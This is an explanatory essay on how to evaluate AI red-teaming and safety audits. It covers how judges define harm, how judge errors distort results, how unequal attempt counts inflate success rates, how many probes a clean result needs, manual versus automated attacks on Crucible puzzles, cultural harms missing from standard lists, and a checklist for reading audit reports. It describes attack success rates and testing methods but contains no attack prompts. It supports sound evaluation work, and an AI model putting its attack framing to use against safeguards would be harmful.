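The researcher's labels are only one person's opinion, and people disagree partly because they define harm differently. Some judges count any reply other than a refusal as harmful, while others require something that could plausibly hurt someone. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 once wrote an absurd story about pirates, which is harmful by the first standard but not the second. Only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

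The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff score. When one judge rated replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes, but 1.3% if only 5s did.

Wan and colleagues add that a human judge's knowledge affects the verdict. A programmer can tell whether code would work, but may believe an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. An organisation should therefore choose its judges as carefully as its auditors.

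### What a fair comparison needs

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, success rates can be compared only if they describe comparable things and the judging measures them accurately.

Giving methods different numbers of attempts can break the first condition. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 replies to each request and counted a success if the most promising reply was harmful. They generated only one reply per request for the established method. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98).

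The probes also have to test for something harmful. Another study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. It reported a success rate above 80% for prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and thought that answering only one of them would clearly break the policy.

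Using the same judge for both sides of a comparison is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose two models each fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's outputs. If it recognises 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless outputs, the observed failure rate is 46%. If it recognises 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless outputs, the observed rate is 60%, although the two models fail equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method.

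For the same reason, studies that compare auditing tools should not let auditors decide whether their own probes succeeded. The students who tested HAAC judged their own. It would be better to mix the conversations from both tools, remove anything that reveals which tool was used, and give them all to the same judges, who then cannot favour the tool they expect to win. The judges might still misjudge polished, AI-written probes more often than clumsy human ones, so experts should check a sample from each tool. Both groups of auditors also need the same target model, time limit and maximum number of attempts.

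### What a clean result shows

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the model is safe or that the auditors did not look hard enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many probes are needed to tell the difference, with much the same arithmetic as for panel size. If a model fails on 1% of probes, 299 independent probes have only a 5% chance of finding no failure. AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests reused most by the papers in Wan and colleagues' review, has 520 requests. If a model fails on 0.1% of probes, a set of that size has a 59% chance of finding no failure (0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.59).

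Probes from a user audit are rarely independent. Twenty small variations on one question may reveal little more than a single test, so finding no failures in 299 such probes is weaker evidence than finding none in 299 independent ones.

Skilled auditors can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a team can make 90% of unsafe models fail, but only 10% of safe ones. If the team tests a new model and gets no failure, that result is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (0.9 / 0.1). But if the team can also make 90% of safe models fail, the same result is no evidence of safety. The success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so Kaur considers it the wrong measure of an audit's value. An organiser could test how well its auditors tell safe models from unsafe ones by giving them one version with known faults and another in which developers have fixed those faults.

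### People and automated red-teaming

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a website where users attack AI systems to solve security puzzles. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

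People still had to set up the automation in the 347 "automated" cases, and in 187 of them the same user also worked on the puzzle by hand. Those mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones.

Users chose their own approach, so the gap in success rates may reflect differences among the users. Suppose skilled users solve 80% of puzzles and everyone else solves 45%, whichever approach they use. If skilled users accounted for 70% of the automated cases and 7% of the manual ones, the success rates would be 69.5% and 47.5%, even though automation made no difference. Persistence may also matter. The researchers began by labelling sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so most people who gave up early counted as manual failures.

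The Crucible data also show how much the success rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per puzzle. Only 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried.

Security puzzles suit automation because software can check each answer and try again. A program that solves them well may still be poor at deciding whether a picture insults somebody.

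#### Harms missing from the list

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automation is better than people at searching for harms on a fixed list but can't find harms the list leaves out. The paper compares this to cryptography, where researchers spent years on the mathematics of secure systems. In 1993, Ross Anderson found that almost all the cash machine fraud he examined came from faulty implementation and human procedures.

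Gaikwad also tested a small open model with 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An AI classifier flagged none of the English replies as unsafe and 35 of the 375 replies in other languages. But Gaikwad did not check its judgements against those of native speakers, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 9% of the non-English replies would have produced the same result even if none were unsafe. Software did all the translating, testing and judging, so the experiment also shows what automation can do once someone has extended the list.

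*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on cultural harms. After workshops on AI safety, students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states submitted 26,139 pictures they considered harmful, with the prompts that produced them. One student asked for an "Ewe surgeon", meaning a surgeon from the Ewe ethnic group in Ghana, and got a white man operating on a sheep. Others objected to a man waving with his left hand, which is frowned upon in parts of Ghana, and to a cat's eye, which some Nigerian participants associated with witchcraft. The form's standard types of harm did not cover many of these complaints.

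The researchers compared the results with those of Adversarial Nibbler, the open online challenge, which used the same interface. Each region's set of prompts included 25 to 55 languages, compared with 21 in the online set. The online prompts mentioned specific cultures more often (74% against 58%), but the regional ones covered a wider range of subjects, such as food, rituals and social customs. The comparison is uneven because one person wrote much of the online set and each regional set had at least twice as many prompts.

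ShieldGemma 2, an automated image classifier, rated 55.5% of the students' pictures as safe. It checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so it isn't surprising that it passed pictures containing stereotypes. But it also passed 85% of the pictures that students had labelled sexually explicit, so either it missed many explicit pictures or the students applied a much stricter standard.

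Both groups in this comparison were people, so the study can't show that an automated system would have missed the same failures. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) is automated. It rewrites standard image prompts for particular cultures and scores the results with judges adapted to each culture. A single fixed judge agreed with the adapted judges on content that is harmful in any culture, but where the verdict depended on culture, it rated as harmful content that the adapted judges did not.

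A direct test would give local people and an automated system the same budget, then have other local people judge all the findings without knowing where they came from. Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people did. Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to have people decide which harms belong on the list and use software to search for those harms. That division may not last, since some practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* warned that companies could replace human auditors with auditing agents.

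### The "security theater" criticism

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every AI risk comes close to security theater, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, including DEF CON 2023 and companies' tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Many had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Testers with little time kept returning to risks that were easy to trigger, so the harder ones may have gone untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful outputs, and only one led to a published full set of attacks.

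Feffer and colleagues relied on public documents and acknowledge that companies may do effective red-teaming in private. Six early cases also can't show how common the problem is now.

A stronger reply is that red-teaming doesn't have to measure safety to be useful. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism, because one confirmed example shows that a model can fail, whatever the success rate. Such examples sometimes lead to changes, such as the warning in OLMo's documentation.

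This reply works for a company that uses an audit to find faults, but not for one that uses it to declare a model safe. One way to tell them apart is to ask what result would have delayed the release. If no result could have changed the company's plans, the criticism is fair. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to decide before testing how much risk is acceptable, and to say afterwards who will fix the faults and how to tell whether the fixes worked.

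### The charge of token participation

A company can invite users to audit its model and advertise that it consulted the people the model might harm, while its own staff still decide what counts as a failure and what to fix. Interviews by Deng and colleagues at technology firms give this concern some support, since business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside a product's target audience.

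One reply is that participants benefit. Kim and colleagues found that red-teaming gave the Korean students and graduates a greater sense of agency. That matters to them, but people can feel that their work has influence when it doesn't. This feeling could even make tokenism more effective, because satisfied participants are less likely to ask what happened to their findings.

Evidence of actual influence is more mixed. In Rastogi and colleagues' work in Africa and India, university staff guided the students and checked their submissions, and the researchers used students' written comments to identify new types of harm. But the researchers also told the staff which kinds of prompt to discourage. Only 0.3% of the Nigerian submissions came with written comments, so the researchers left Nigeria out of the analysis of new harms. The paper also leaves open how developers should respond to complaints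 such as those about bad omens. The work was also hard on the students, and in Punjab about 39% of them used the counsellor that the project provided.

Excluding outsiders altogether is no better. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who study red-teaming. Some found it hard to decide what counted as a successful attack when the answer depended on law or culture, but none reported working on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

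Participants have real influence if they can change what the audit covers, what counts as harm or what the developer fixes. The experts in Singapore's first challenge had some influence over what the audit covered, because they proposed and voted on the kinds of bias to test. Influence over fixes is easy to check if the developer publishes what it did about each finding it accepted and why it rejected the others.

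### A checklist for reading an audit report

Several of these questions adapt the longer list that Feffer and colleagues wrote for organisers.

- Does the report claim that a failure is possible, that it is common, or that the model is safe? A single confirmed example is enough only for the first claim.
- Who decided what counted as a failure, and did they know which model or tool they were judging?
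- How many failures did the judges miss, and how many harmless outputs did they wrongly flag?
- How many attempts did each success take, and how many of the findings are really different?
- Which languages, groups and topics did nobody test?
- If the auditors found nothing, have they managed to find known faults in a similar model?
- What result would have delayed the release, and who had the power to delay it?
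- After each fix, did anyone repeat the original probe several times and try new ones?
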